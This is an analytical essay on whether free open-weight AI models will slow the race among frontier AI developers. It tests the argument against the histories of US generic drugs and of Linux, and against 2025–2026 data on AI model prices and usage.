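# Why software and generic-drug commoditization may mislead about frontier AI racing

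## The claim that free models will slow the AI race

Open-weight models are AI models that anyone can download and run. Several companies, mostly Chinese, give strong ones away, and by mid-2026 the best came close to the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Some observers expect this to slow the race among AI companies. They reason that a company spends billions of dollars on its next model because it hopes to gain a great deal by being ahead, and that a free rival takes away much of that gain. The usual historical parallels are Linux, the free operating system that displaced expensive ones on servers, and generic drugs, the cheap copies that other manufacturers may sell once a patent ends.

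The claim drew wide attention in July 2026. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. The next day Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote on X that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" and "deter further AI capex" (capital expenditure, mostly on chips and data centres). He was criticizing people who like open models but also want AI to advance as fast as possible (post republished in full by another user, onusoz, 2026). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open models, replied in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that Ball was right about the effect but that it was welcome, because it leaves more time to deal with new capabilities and keeps power from collecting in a few companies. Their agreement about the effect is somewhat notable because they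 come from opposite sides of the market, but neither estimated how large the slowdown would be.

### Terms

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict text well. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, the weights encode much of what the model has learned. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access through its own service or a licensed host, while the developer of an open-weight model posts them for download. Posting the weights is less than "open source" in the software sense, because the training data and code can stay private and usually do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of the training data that the standard definition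 of open source requires. People who download Kimi K3 can run and adapt it, but they cannot rebuild it from its training data and code as programmers can rebuild Linux from its source code.

The frontier is the highest capability any model has reached by a given date. When the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, it is called the open follower. The lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model reaching it.

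Fixed cost is the cost of creating a product once, and marginal cost is the cost of supplying one more unit. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, classed AI models with books and television shows in *Competition, Innovation, and Research*, part of a 2024 report, because they cost a great deal to make and little to reproduce. That is true of copying the file, but running the model adds a cost with each use, as the analyst Ben Thompson stressed in Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?*. A company that spends $1 million on research spends the same amount whether it sells $100,000 or $100 million of the product, but its computing bill grows with every sale. A free download therefore spares the user the fixed cost but not the marginal cost of running the model.

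Commoditization is the process by which buyers come to treat rival products as interchangeable, so that price falls towards marginal cost. Thompson gives oil, copper and wheat as examples of commodities. He excludes tokens, the fragments of text that models process and vendors bill for, because one model may need many more of them than another to reach the same answer. But the answer itself can be a commodity. Several models can already write the code for a basic business application, and the buyer has little reason to care which one did. A model may therefore be a commodity for some tasks but not others.

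A complement is a product that is worth more when another product is cheap or plentiful, as cloud hosting is when the software it runs is free. A profit-seeking company might pay to build a model and then give it away because it sells a complement. The newsletter A Letter a Day put Nvidia's investment in open-weight research at $26 billion in June 2026 and said the motive was that every dollar a closed developer collects for its model is a dollar not spent on Nvidia's chips.

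A developer is racing when it spends more, moves faster or takes more risk than it would if no rival could overtake it. The prize is the profit, influence or security it expects to gain by being ahead.

Spending, speed and risk need not move together. Ball's post is about total spending. A company with no rivals might still build large data centres, so a fall in capex is not quite the same as a fall in racing, although the two probably often coincide. A company with thinner margins may order fewer chips but launch a model it has already trained sooner, because its customers will leave once a free equivalent of its old model appears. Safety could also get worse while spending falls. Kannegieter (2025), in *Taking AI Commoditization Seriously*, observed that the safety testing and usage rules at OpenAI or Anthropic restrain people only while they use those companies' models, and that each additional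 producer makes voluntary standards harder to agree on.

### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. A free model that is nearly as good as the paid ones forces their price down.
2. Lower prices shrink the prize for being first.
3. A smaller prize weakens the reason to race.
4. Operating systems and generic drugs show that this happens.
5. AI is like them in the respects that matter.

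Premise 1 has a plausible mechanism. Once a model's weights are public, any company with servers can sell access to it, and competition among these hosts pushes the price toward the cost of computing, as Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* notes. Closed developers face this pressure even if few customers actually leave. The 2026 essay *Open weights are quietly closing up* applies the theory of contestable markets, in which the mere possibility of switching restrains a dominant seller. It argues that if the large developers raised prices fivefold overnight, a huge number of people would move to open-weight models, especially for less demanding work. The theory strictly assumes that a newcomer risks almost no unrecoverable costs, which is plainly false of training a large model. The essay concedes this mismatch but holds that the option to switch still restrains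 prices.

The claim depends largely on free models being nearly as good as closed ones. Thompson thought the reaction to Kimi K3 was overblown because demand for the very best models exceeded the computing supply, so their developers could charge well above cost regardless of free alternatives. He also reported that K3 used so many more tokens than its closed rival that this canceled out its lower list price.

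Thompson's arithmetic in Stratechery is nonetheless a good guide to premise 2. Suppose three suppliers can each make ten units of an identical good, at a cost of $10, $15 and $20 a unit, and buyers want 25 units at $20. The price settles at $20. The lowest-cost supplier earns $10 on each unit, the middle one earns $5, and the highest-cost one earns nothing and sells only five units. None of them can raise the price to cover its research, because the price follows the running costs of the highest-cost supplier the market still needs. In such a market, a company profits from low running costs and earns nothing for having been first.

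According to the July 2026 essay *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, the large American developers have told investors that frontier intelligence will stay scarce and that their lead will last. Lambert argued in Interconnects that free models undermine this story. They leave the developers less profit to put into the next model, and they lead investors to expect the companies to be worth less in the end and so to put up less money. He did not think either effect would stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the most valuable companies in the world.

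One can accept that prices will fall but deny that the prize will shrink. Thompson expects frontier developers to make up in volume what they lose on each sale, since they probably have the lowest running costs as well as the best models. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, a reply to Ball, Stout (2026) argues that value moves to complements such as data, distribution and applications. He also argues that if customers keep paying for the best model, free substitutes pose little threat, and if they switch, the lead was not worth its price. This leaves out the case that probably worries Ball, in which buyers value a lead but not for long enough to repay the cost of training.

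Premise 3 is about how companies respond when the prize gets smaller, and the evidence for it is thinner. Taylor (2024), in *How do open AI models affect incentive to race*, used a simple model with a single closed developer and guessed that open models, if anything, reduce racing. NTIA described only a possible risk that reliance on open models would reduce incentives for capital-intensive research. The drug comparison offers some reason to expect the opposite. According to *Open weights are quietly closing up*, large drug companies respond to generics by cutting the price of the old product and concentrating on new treatments a step ahead of the copies. An AI company that did the same might well race harder than before.

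### Who has cited the precedents, and for what

Premises 4 and 5 carry the history. Most of the people who have cited that history wanted it for some other purpose.

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made the best-known comparison with Linux in a letter of July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He recalled that the big technology companies had each developed a closed version of the operating system Unix before Linux became the standard, and he expected AI to develop in a similar way. His subject was which kind of model would win, and why a company that does not sell access to models loses little by giving them away. He did not foresee a slower race; he expected Meta's own models to become the most advanced in the industry from the following year. (Meta later kept its Muse Spark model closed for some months after its debut in April 2026 before presenting an open-weight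 version, as The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reported.)

Two years after Zuckerberg's letter, American officials threatened sanctions over Chinese models. They accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to acquire some of its abilities. Technology companies answered with a joint letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories credited the open-source programmers of the 1980s with software that now supports most of the internet. From this they argued that open weights cut costs, sharpen competition, give customers control over their own systems and help to keep the United States in the lead. They did not list slowing anyone down as a benefit. By the end of the week 235 companies had signed, according to RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight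 Models*. Anthropic did not sign, but OpenAI did, about a week after its head of strategic futures had called such models decelerationist.

Other appeals to software history draw different lessons. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) cites Linux and Android as proof that open systems can support highly profitable businesses, while granting that the analogy is imperfect. Mozilla recalls helping to keep any one company from controlling access to the web, and hopes for an equally open market in AI. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot...*, thinks that open source freed developers but failed the ordinary users it set out to free. NTIA notes that open-source software brought innovation and lower costs, but that some large technology companies also used it to entrench their dominance with the help of unpaid contributors. Stout's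 conclusion, that commoditization need not deter investment, is the most directly opposed to the claim. His example is Linux, which became the foundation for Android and much of the cloud-computing business.

Writers who prefer the drug comparison focus mainly on price. *Who's Afraid Of Open Source?*, a newsletter essay of August 2026, calls open-source AI "generic intelligence" and compares it with the copies of Pfizer's cholesterol drug Lipitor sold after its patent ended in 2011. *Open weights are quietly closing up* uses generics to explain why free models hold prices down, and warns that developers may stop releasing them, leaving a few sellers to charge what they like.

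None of these writers defends all five premises. Ball, Lambert and Taylor use economic reasoning to predict less investment or less racing, without citing Linux or Lipitor. Those who do cite Linux or Lipitor are arguing about cost, access, control or national advantage. This is no reason to reject the combined argument, but it means that writers have cited the precedents often but have not tested them on the point that matters for racing.

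### The opposite prediction

Some people expect free models to speed the race up, and commenters on Taylor's post gave several reasons. One imagined a government that considers itself too far behind to catch up and spends its money on other defences. After its researchers learn from a strong new open model and come close to the state of the art, the government decides to spend far more on AI. Lower profits matter little to it because its aim is security. Another commenter argued that founders believe so firmly in their own success that poor prospects for profit will take a long time to slow them, while the wish to stay ahead of the free model affects them immediately. A third described a developer that would like everyone to slow down but also likes having the best open model, so it releases its next model sooner when a competitor publishes a better one.

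Free models can also speed up the race through politics. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released strong open models around the start of 2025, the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment", a reference to the 1957 Soviet satellite that spurred American spending on space. According to *Flooding the AI Frontier*, Washington then encouraged American companies to publish open models of their own, and OpenAI did so, admitting that the Chinese releases were part of its motivation. Kannegieter argues that each new producer makes universal regulation or a pause less feasible, so building faster begins to look like the only strategy left. He notes that this favours the "Manhattan Project for AI" that a congressional commission proposed in 2024.

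These are mostly plausible stories with little measurement behind them. They are objections to premise 3, or to the assumption that the prize is mainly money, and not to premise 1. Some of them could be true even if the slowdown that Ball and Lambert expect happens, because private investors could grow cautious while governments spend more.

### What an argument from precedent must show

A precedent supports a prediction only if the cause of the old result is also present in the new case. It is not enough that in both cases a free or cheap product followed an expensive one.

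The old result, stated narrowly as this test requires, is that cheap copies lowered the price of many drugs. Nobody in this debate disputes that, but premise 4 has to support the whole chain from lower prices to less racing. If a drug company saw the price of its best seller collapse and then put more money into the next drug, the case would support premise 1 and count against premise 3.

Generic drugs are cheap for several reasons. The copy contains the same active ingredient as the original, the original does not change while others are copying it, and the copier pays a small part of what the inventor paid. The law also gives the inventor a period without copies, and the actual length of that period, called effective exclusivity, is usually shorter than the legal patent term. One can check whether each of these conditions is present, absent or altered in AI.

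Not every difference between generic drugs and AI weakens the argument. *Who's Afraid Of Open Source?* acknowledges that in AI nobody waited for a patent to expire. If so, prices should fall earlier than they do for drugs, and the prize should shrink by more. Other differences may work against the claim. Frontier models keep improving while a pill stays the same, so a leader may be able to keep selling something the copies do not yet match. Open models arrive months later, and until then the leader has the market for its newest abilities to itself. Training a model also costs far more than copying a pill, so a steady supply of free models needs someone to keep paying for them. Distillation supports the claim, however, because it gives followers a cheaper route to what the leader has just built.

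## What happened with operating systems and generic drugs

Generic drugs are cheap largely because of a 1984 US law, the Drug Price Competition and Patent Term Restoration Act (Hatch-Waxman), which still governs when and how copies of most drugs reach pharmacies. Programmers did not need such a law to create Linux, because they were rewriting a system whose workings were already public. Economists have also studied the drug case much more closely than the software case, especially what the original developers did with their research once the copies arrived.

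### How a generic drug reaches the market

A company that develops a new drug, the originator, has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) through clinical trials that the drug is safe and works. Hatch-Waxman lets later companies rely on those trials. A generic maker has to show only that its product is bioequivalent, meaning it delivers the same amount of the same active ingredient into the body at about the same speed.

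This spares the generic maker most of the originator's cost, although that cost is hard to estimate. *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins, 2014) cites an estimate of almost $2.6 billion per new drug, but describes it as controversial and says the only certainty is that costs are high and still rising. The generic maker pays for bioequivalence tests and production, but not for failed drugs, because it can wait to see which drugs succeed.

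Hatch-Waxman's shortcut did not cover biologics, the large-molecule drugs that companies usually make in living cells, so anyone who wanted to copy one had to run separate clinical trials. Congress created a shorter route in 2010, though it still generally requires some trials, and the first copy of a biologic entered the US market in March 2015. Europe has had such copies for longer, and Branstetter and colleagues infer from its experience that they will be rarer than ordinary generics, arrive later and offer much smaller discounts. Cheap copying therefore depends on a drug being simple enough to reproduce exactly and on a regulator that accepts the originator's evidence.

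The law also delays generic copies. A US patent lasts twenty years from filing, but drug companies often file long before they know whether a compound has any medical value, so trials and review use up much of the term. Hatch-Waxman restores up to five years, as long as the extended patent ends no later than fourteen years after approval. Separately, no generic version of a new chemical drug may enter the market for five years after approval, whatever the state of the patents. This "data exclusivity" lasts twelve years for biologics.

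After the five years end, only patents protect the originator, and generic makers can challenge them. In a Paragraph IV challenge, a generic maker argues that a patent is invalid or that its own product does not infringe it. A successful challenger shares the market with only the originator for six months. The number of these challenges rose from one in 1994 to 44 in 2007 and 230 in 2010, and by the end of the 2000s they accounted for more than 40 percent of generic entry. Effective exclusivity for a chemical drug therefore usually lasts between five years and the remaining life of the patent, and the originator cannot know exactly how long it will last when it begins the research.

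### How far prices fall

How far a drug's price falls depends heavily on how many companies make the generic. *Generic Competition and Drug Prices* (Conrad and Lutter 2019), a report for the FDA, covers 181 drug products that got their first generic between 2015 and 2017. It compares each month's generic price with the brand's price in the three months before the first generic arrived, using both the average price manufacturers received and the invoice prices pharmacies paid.

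| Generic makers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median generic price, as a share of the brand's earlier price (manufacturers' prices) | 61% | 47% | 32% | 21% | 14% | 6% | 1% |
| The same, from pharmacy invoices | 70% | 56% | 45% | 27% | 15% | 10% | 2% |

These figures leave out the rebates that brand manufacturers pay to insurers' purchasing agents, so the true gap between brand and generic may be smaller. They also cover only drugs that retail pharmacies sell.

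Estimates of the price drop are smaller when they follow the same drug over time. *Analysis of New Generic Markets* (2025), from ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, tracked drugs in Medicare's records for three years after the first generic entered. It estimated that prices fell about 20 percent with three sellers and 70 to 80 percent with ten or more. Much of the difference is probably due to method. Conrad and Lutter compare medians across different drugs, and the drugs with ten makers tend to be popular ones that may differ from the rest in other ways. ASPE compares each drug with itself as more sellers enter and adjusts for market size.

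Generic prices fall to a few cents on the dollar mainly for popular drugs. About 60 percent of the drugs in ASPE's sample had fewer than 5,000 Medicare users a month, and these averaged about three sellers each. In Conrad and Lutter's sample, 61 percent of the monthly observations had only one or two generic makers. The fall also takes time. Serra-Burriel and colleagues (2024), whose results ASPE tabulates, found that prices were 32 percent lower in the first year after generic entry and 82 percent lower after eight years.

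The generic-drug evidence supports the AI argument's premise that copies push prices down, but a single copier does not push them down very far. An open-weight model is probably closer to a drug with many generic makers from the start, since many hosts can offer it at once.

### From Unix to Linux

An operating system manages a computer's hardware and lets other programs run on it. According to RedMonk, manufacturers freely shared the source code of the first mainframe operating systems with their customers, and it took more than a decade for anyone to think of making money from the software instead of the machine.

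Researchers at AT&T's Bell Labs began writing Unix in 1969. AT&T licensed it to universities and computer makers, and companies such as Sun Microsystems, IBM and Hewlett-Packard sold their own versions, mostly with their own machines. These versions became increasingly different, which made it harder to write programs that ran on more than one of them. In 1988 the engineering association IEEE published a standard, POSIX, that listed the requests a program could make of the system, such as opening a file or starting another program, and specified how the system should respond.

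A published interface of this kind specifies what a system must do without revealing the code that does it. Anyone can write new code that behaves the same way, and existing programs will then run on it with little change. Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, started writing the core of such a system in 1991. That core, combined with free tools the GNU project had been writing since the 1980s, became the system people call Linux.

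Linux came 22 years after Unix, whose design had changed slowly enough for a small group to catch up. In 2003 Steve Ballmer, then Microsoft's chief executive, dismissed Linux as "a clone of an operating system that is 20-plus years old". He meant this as criticism, but it also helps explain why the project was feasible.

Legal protection mattered much less for operating systems than for drugs. Copyright covers the text of a program, so it does not stop someone from writing different code that does the same job. The best-known legal attack on Linux came only after it had become a commercial success. SCO, a company that claimed rights in one version of Unix, threatened Linux users with lawsuits and sought $1 billion from IBM.

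Nobody had to pay for Linux's development all at once. *Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006), a study of competition between Linux and Windows, reviews research on why people contribute to open-source software. Some programmers wanted to impress employers and peers, while others needed the software themselves and fixed the problems they ran into. A study of Apache, the free web server, suggested that such a project needs a core of no more than about 15 people, who write over 80 percent of the new functions, with perhaps ten times as many people repairing defects and ten times as many again reporting them.

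IBM was one of the main corporate sponsors of Linux, and some large customers contributed code and programmers' time because they wanted to depend less on Microsoft. When Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat wrote, people already disagreed about how much of Linux's success came from this support and how much from the way its programmers worked.

### Where the profit in software went

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) uses the spread of open-source software as a precedent for AI. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, says that established vendors at first saw free software as a threat to their existence, but that three decades later both open-source and proprietary software are profitable.

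Free and paid software often served different customers. Organizations with their own engineers valued code that they could inspect, change and install on thousands of machines without paying a fee for each. Most other buyers wanted a finished system with support and training. Vendors also shifted from selling licences to selling managed databases, security, consulting and other services around the software. Demand also grew as free web servers made websites cheaper to build. The commercial internet that followed needed a great many databases and, later, cloud computers, which companies sold at a profit.

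Some vendors made money directly from the free product. Microsoft went from open hostility toward Linux to selling it on Azure, its cloud service. Amazon's cloud business rents out open-source database software that Amazon did not create. Oracle, whose main product is a paid database, acquired the free database MySQL when it bought Sun Microsystems in 2010. RedMonk describes open source as "a tactic, not a business model". That fits these cases, since each company gave away or supported one layer to charge for another. Taboga argues more generally that a company that controls a bottleneck, such as distribution or the customer relationship, gains when everything next to it becomes cheap.

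Some of the companies that lost out did not share in the gains. Taboga concedes that companies suffered when their core product had a free substitute, and sellers of commercial Unix were the most exposed. Linux was a close substitute for their systems but a much weaker one for Windows, because programs written for Windows generally did not run on Linux.

Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat built a mathematical model of why Windows survived. In each period a new group of users arrives and each user either buys Windows or downloads Linux for nothing. Users differ in how much they care about having a good operating system. Let W be the value of Windows to the keenest user and L the value of Linux to the same user. If Microsoft wants to sell to a share q of the new users, the highest price it can charge is

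p = (W − L)(1 − q).

The price of Windows depends on how much more users value it than Linux, so Microsoft cannot charge for the value that Linux also provides. If Windows is worth $100 and Linux $70 to the user who values them most, nobody will pay more than $30 for Windows, and a price of $15 will sell it to half of the new users. If Linux becomes as good as Windows, the price of Windows falls to zero.

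W and L change over time, because each system becomes more valuable as more people use it. Users report faults, and outside programmers write more software for the popular system. In the model, Linux learns more from each user than Windows does, as its supporters claimed. Even so, Windows can stay in the market indefinitely if Microsoft sets its price below the level that would maximize today's profit. The lower price keeps enough users on Windows for W to stay above L, and Microsoft earns some profit, though less than a monopolist would. If Microsoft considered only today's profit, it would eventually lose the market.

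However, Windows cannot survive in the model if the effect of past sales on its value fades too quickly. It can also fail if enough customers, such as government offices with a policy of using open-source software, commit to Linux whatever the price. Microsoft is also more likely to exit if it must pay a fixed development cost in every period. This is probably the most relevant point for AI, where development costs are very high, but the paper mentions it only in passing.

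In this model, illegal copies of Windows cost Microsoft some sales but also add to the number of Windows users, which makes Windows more valuable and Linux less so. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat compared server shipments in 45 countries in 2001 and found that Linux did worse against Windows where piracy was more common. The relationship was fairly weak, and a pattern that strong would appear by chance about one time in eleven. Drugs have no equivalent effect, since a copy of a pill takes sales from the brand without making the brand work any better.

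### Did the originators do less research?

The history so far supports the first two premises of the claim about AI reasonably well, at least for the copied product, since prices fell and the seller of the original usually earned less from it. The premise that a smaller prize leads to less effort on the next product needs separate evidence, and the best available evidence is about drugs.

Branstetter and colleagues studied the US market from 1998 to 2010, when generics went from about half of prescriptions to more than 70 percent. For each company and year, they counted the new compounds that entered laboratory testing or first trials in people, and sorted them into treatment areas such as diuretics or beta blockers. They compared these counts with the generic competition the company had faced in the same area a year earlier. They measured competition as the volume of generics sold in the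 area divided by the combined volume of generics and the company's own branded drugs.

In the main estimate, a 10 percent increase in generic competition, for example from 50 to 55 percent on this measure, was associated with 6.7 percent fewer new compounds from that company in that area. The decrease was nearly as large (6 percent) for compounds that would be the first of their kind, so companies were not just dropping minor variations on old drugs.

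This could have been a coincidence of timing. If a company's research on heart drugs had been going badly for years, it would have few new heart drugs to replace the old ones as their patents ran out. Its measured generic competition would rise, and it would also start fewer new projects, so generics would look like the cause of a decline that had started before them. The study addressed this partly by controlling for each company's past successes and failures, and partly by using Paragraph IV challenges, whose number jumped because of court decisions and rule changes that had little to do with any one company's research. The estimated effect was negative under every method, but its size ranged from about 3 percent to almost 14 percent.

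Two further checks make a causal reading more plausible. Generic competition had no significant effect on compounds that had already reached later, more expensive trials, where a company has much less reason to stop. It also had no significant effect in epilepsy, depression and psychosis, where doctors are reluctant to switch a patient from a drug that works to a different one just because it is cheaper.

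Originators retreated from areas full of generics, but the total number of compounds in early development rose over the same period. Companies moved their research to areas with fewer generics, and within each area they shifted from chemical drugs towards biologics, which generic makers could not yet copy through the abbreviated approval process. Companies with the strongest record of new drugs in an area barely cut back there, and most of the decline came from weaker companies.

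The decline also looks smaller when all the companies in a treatment area are counted together. The same 10 percent increase in generic competition then went with only about 1.1 percent fewer compounds, and the result was statistically borderline. The decline may be smaller partly because strong companies carried on while weak ones left. The sample excludes companies with no drug on the market, where many biologics projects begin, although a project counts once a larger company licenses it.

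Generics may still have affected total research. The study compares companies and treatment areas with one another in the same years, so it would miss anything that reduced research everywhere by the same proportion. Early-stage work rose, but it might have risen faster if originators had been protected for longer, and other research that Branstetter and colleagues cite suggests that it would have. Goldman and colleagues (2011) estimated that giving chemical drugs the same twelve years of data exclusivity as biologics would produce 228 more drugs over 40 years. Cook and colleagues (2010) found signs in economy-wide data that generic competition had reduced drug research, although such data make it hard to rule out other causes.

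Approvals of new drugs peaked in 1996 and then declined, while the industry's research spending kept growing. Branstetter and colleagues do not think generics caused this fall in productivity, but they accept that generics may have pushed companies towards diseases with few existing treatments, where projects fail more often. Lower profits in one market could therefore reduce the number of new products, at least for a while, without reducing research spending.

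The drug record seems to be better evidence that companies change direction than that they slow down. It suggests that they respond to expected profits, as the claim about AI assumes, but mostly by moving to areas without generic competition. In AI, that response could look much like racing. The retreat of weaker companies is more encouraging for the claim, since a race with fewer entrants may be calmer, though the drug evidence cannot settle that.

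The law also delays generics. When a company decides whether to develop a drug, it can count on several years of sales without copies, and Congress designed the system so that those years would pay for the research. Generics mostly take away later profits. The drug record is therefore weak evidence of what companies would do if copies arrived within months of launch.

There is much less evidence on how commoditization affected software research. Microsoft executives made the decelerationist argument at the time, saying repeatedly that open-source software threatened the incentive to innovate. Ballmer argued that customers had seen far more innovation from Microsoft than from the Linux community. Bitzer (2000), one of the first economic models of competition between free and paid software, concluded that the more alike the products were, the more likely it was that prices would fall below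 the paid developer's average cost and that the developer would abandon development.

Taboga takes the opposite view. He writes that pressure from open alternatives constantly pushed closed developers to innovate, and that innovation did not stall. He gives no figures for research spending or new products, so this is an impression, though a reasonable one given the amount of new software that companies have sold since the 1990s. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model cannot settle the question either. In it, Microsoft chooses only a price, and quality improves automatically as the number of users grows, so there is no research budget that Linux could shrink.

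Bitzer's condition may reconcile the two views. Unix sellers faced a free product that did almost the same thing as theirs, so they may well have cut back on developing Unix itself. Windows differed more from Linux because it had its own programs and users, so Microsoft could keep charging for it. A full answer would require research budgets for the Unix sellers and Microsoft before and after Linux, and some idea of where the money went once the companies moved into services and cloud computing.

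On the points that matter most for a comparison with AI, the two cases look like this:

| Feature | Generic drugs (US, since 1984) | Linux |
|---|---|---|
| What the copiers copied | A fixed active ingredient | The published behaviour of Unix, with newly written code |
| Delay before the copy | At least five years from approval for a new chemical drug; often longer, until patents expire or a challenge succeeds | 22 years from the start of Unix, then most of a decade before wide commercial use |
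| Cost of the copy | Bioequivalence tests and production, against a disputed $2.6 billion for a new drug | Years of programmers' time, in many small contributions |
| Legal protection of the original | Patents and data exclusivity, which block copies for a limited time | Copyright in the code, which did not prevent a rewrite |
| Who paid for the copy | Generic makers, who recover the cost from sales | Volunteers, users who needed the software, and companies such as IBM |
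| Originators' later research | Fell in areas with many generics; total early-stage work rose and shifted towards biologics | Not measured; vendors that did well moved into services and cloud computing |

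## Copying a finished product and copying a changing one

Generic drug makers and Linux developers both copied a fixed target. A generic can be checked with bioequivalence tests, and a Unix-like system can be checked against the POSIX standard. A copy that passes today will probably still pass in ten years, because the drug molecule never changes and the POSIX interface changes slowly.

No such standard exists for AI models. An open-weight model has different weights from the closed model it competes with and gives different answers. When people say it has caught up, they mean that it scores as well on some set of tests. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, measured catching up this way. For each week, they took the best score any closed model had reached and counted the weeks until an open model equalled it. The count fell as a strong open release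 came nearer, then jumped when a closed developer released something better. So by the time an open-weight model matches a level of capability, the best closed models have usually passed it.

Equal test scores are also a looser standard than bioequivalence. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) warned that an average over many tests can hide a far worse result on one of them, and that developers can easily tune their models to public tests.

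Buyers do not seem to treat models with similar scores as interchangeable either. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, tracked usage on OpenRouter, where software developers pay by the token to use hundreds of models from different companies. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of its predecessor fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while the leading OpenAI and Google models lost very little. This is only a before-and-after comparison, but it suggests that customers wanted a better Claude, not just any model with a higher score.

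A single open-weight model that many companies host is closer to a generic drug. Nagle and Yue counted 16 hosts for DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter. But Demirer and colleagues found that hosts of the same open model charged very different prices, and that faster hosts tended to charge more.

### When a task stops needing a better model

Whether a buyer should pay for the newest closed model depends on what a failure costs. Suppose the closed model completes a task with probability s₁ and the open follower with probability s₂. A failure costs the buyer V to put right, and the closed model costs d more per attempt. The closed model is worth the extra money only if

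(s₁ − s₂) × V > d.

Once this no longer holds, the open follower is good enough for that task, and further progress at the frontier does not change the buyer's choice.

Suppose a shop translates product descriptions of about 300 tokens each. Taboga lists July 2026 prices of $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written for Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's leading model. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model before Kimi K3, cost $1.40 and $4.40. Translating a hundred descriptions would then cost about $1.80 with the closed model and 17 cents with the open one. If the closed model gets 99 right and the open one 98, and an employee can fix a bad translation for 50 cents, the shop would pay $1.63 more for the closed model to save 50 cents on corrections. It should use the open model, and it will have no reason to look at next year's frontier model.

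Suppose a software company wants a model to repair a fault in a large program. If the model fails, an engineer must spend four hours on the repair at $100 an hour, so each failure costs $400. An attempt that reads two million tokens and writes 100,000 costs about $25 with the closed model and $3 with the open one. If the closed model succeeds 70 percent of the time and the open one 50 percent, the closed model costs $22 more per attempt but saves an average of $80 in engineering time. A year later the open model may reach 70 percent, but the company will still pay for the newest closed model if that one has reached 85 percent. It would switch only when both models nearly always succeed, since a closed model that succeeds 99 percent of the time saves just $8 more in engineering time than an open one that succeeds 97 percent of the time.

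The success rates and labour costs here are invented, but buyers did behave somewhat like this in 2025. Demirer and colleagues rated models on an index of eight tests. The best model scored above 0.7 at the end of the year, while the models people used averaged 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. Translation users paid $0.17 per million input tokens. Programmers moved to each new Claude model almost as soon as Anthropic released it.

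For translation, AI behaves much like a drug whose patent has ended. For difficult repairs, it behaves more like a drug still under patent, except that the developer has to keep replacing the product to keep its protection. Tasks can differ in this way within an occupation as well as between occupations. Late in 2025 many programmers took up Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap and fast model from Elon Musk's company xAI, so a good deal of everyday programming had probably reached the same point as translation.

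A low price does not always come from open models or from many sellers. Translation was the most concentrated of the uses Demirer and colleagues examined, with one seller handling most of it.

### The price of a fixed capability

The price of a given level of capability has fallen quickly. Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their index score and tracked the lowest price in each group. For models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, that price fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years. For comparison, the median generic drug with ten or more makers costs about a hundredth of the brand's earlier price.

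Yet the average price OpenRouter's customers paid barely changed during 2025. It stayed near $1 per million tokens read and moved between about $2 and $4 per million written. Customers used better models as the year went on, and the usage-weighted median index score rose from 0.30 to 0.44. Closed developers mostly kept each model at its launch price and charged about the same for its successor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, cost the same.

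The price of the best available capability also fell slowly. In January 2025, according to Taboga's figures, OpenAI's o1-preview cost $15 per million tokens read and $60 per million written. Eighteen months later, Claude Fable 5 cost a third less to read and a sixth less to write. That was still well above the $3 and $15 that Anthropic charged for its main model in January 2025. Prices per token are an imperfect guide, but they did not collapse for the best models as they did for older capabilities.

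A thousandfold fall in the price of GPT-4's abilities is therefore about as poor a guide to the price of frontier AI as the price of generic Lipitor is to the price of a new cancer drug. Older abilities can become much cheaper while frontier AI stays expensive, so a developer whose income comes from its newest model loses much less than the thousandfold figure suggests.

Prices drop steeply just behind the frontier. Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests in July 2026 cost $5,631 on Claude Fable 5, $2,437 on Kimi K3 and $712 on GLM-5.2. K3 scored higher than GLM-5.2, so the open model closest to the frontier had the smaller discount.

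It is also hard to say how much open models contributed to the thousandfold fall. Better chips and more efficient methods lower the cost of running any model, and closed developers sell cheap small models of their own. Nagle and Yue estimated that if open-model users on OpenRouter had switched to the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, their extra spending would have equaled only 1.0 to 3.5 percent of the platform's revenue. This estimate holds closed models' prices constant, so it leaves out any pressure that open models put on those prices.

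### What buyers were paying for in 2025

If near-equal models were interchangeable, buyers should have moved to the cheaper ones. Nagle and Yue tested this with OpenRouter's records for May to September 2025. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones on average, weighted by usage, and scored about 90 percent as high on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. Closed models still handled about 80 percent of tokens and earned about 96 percent of revenue.

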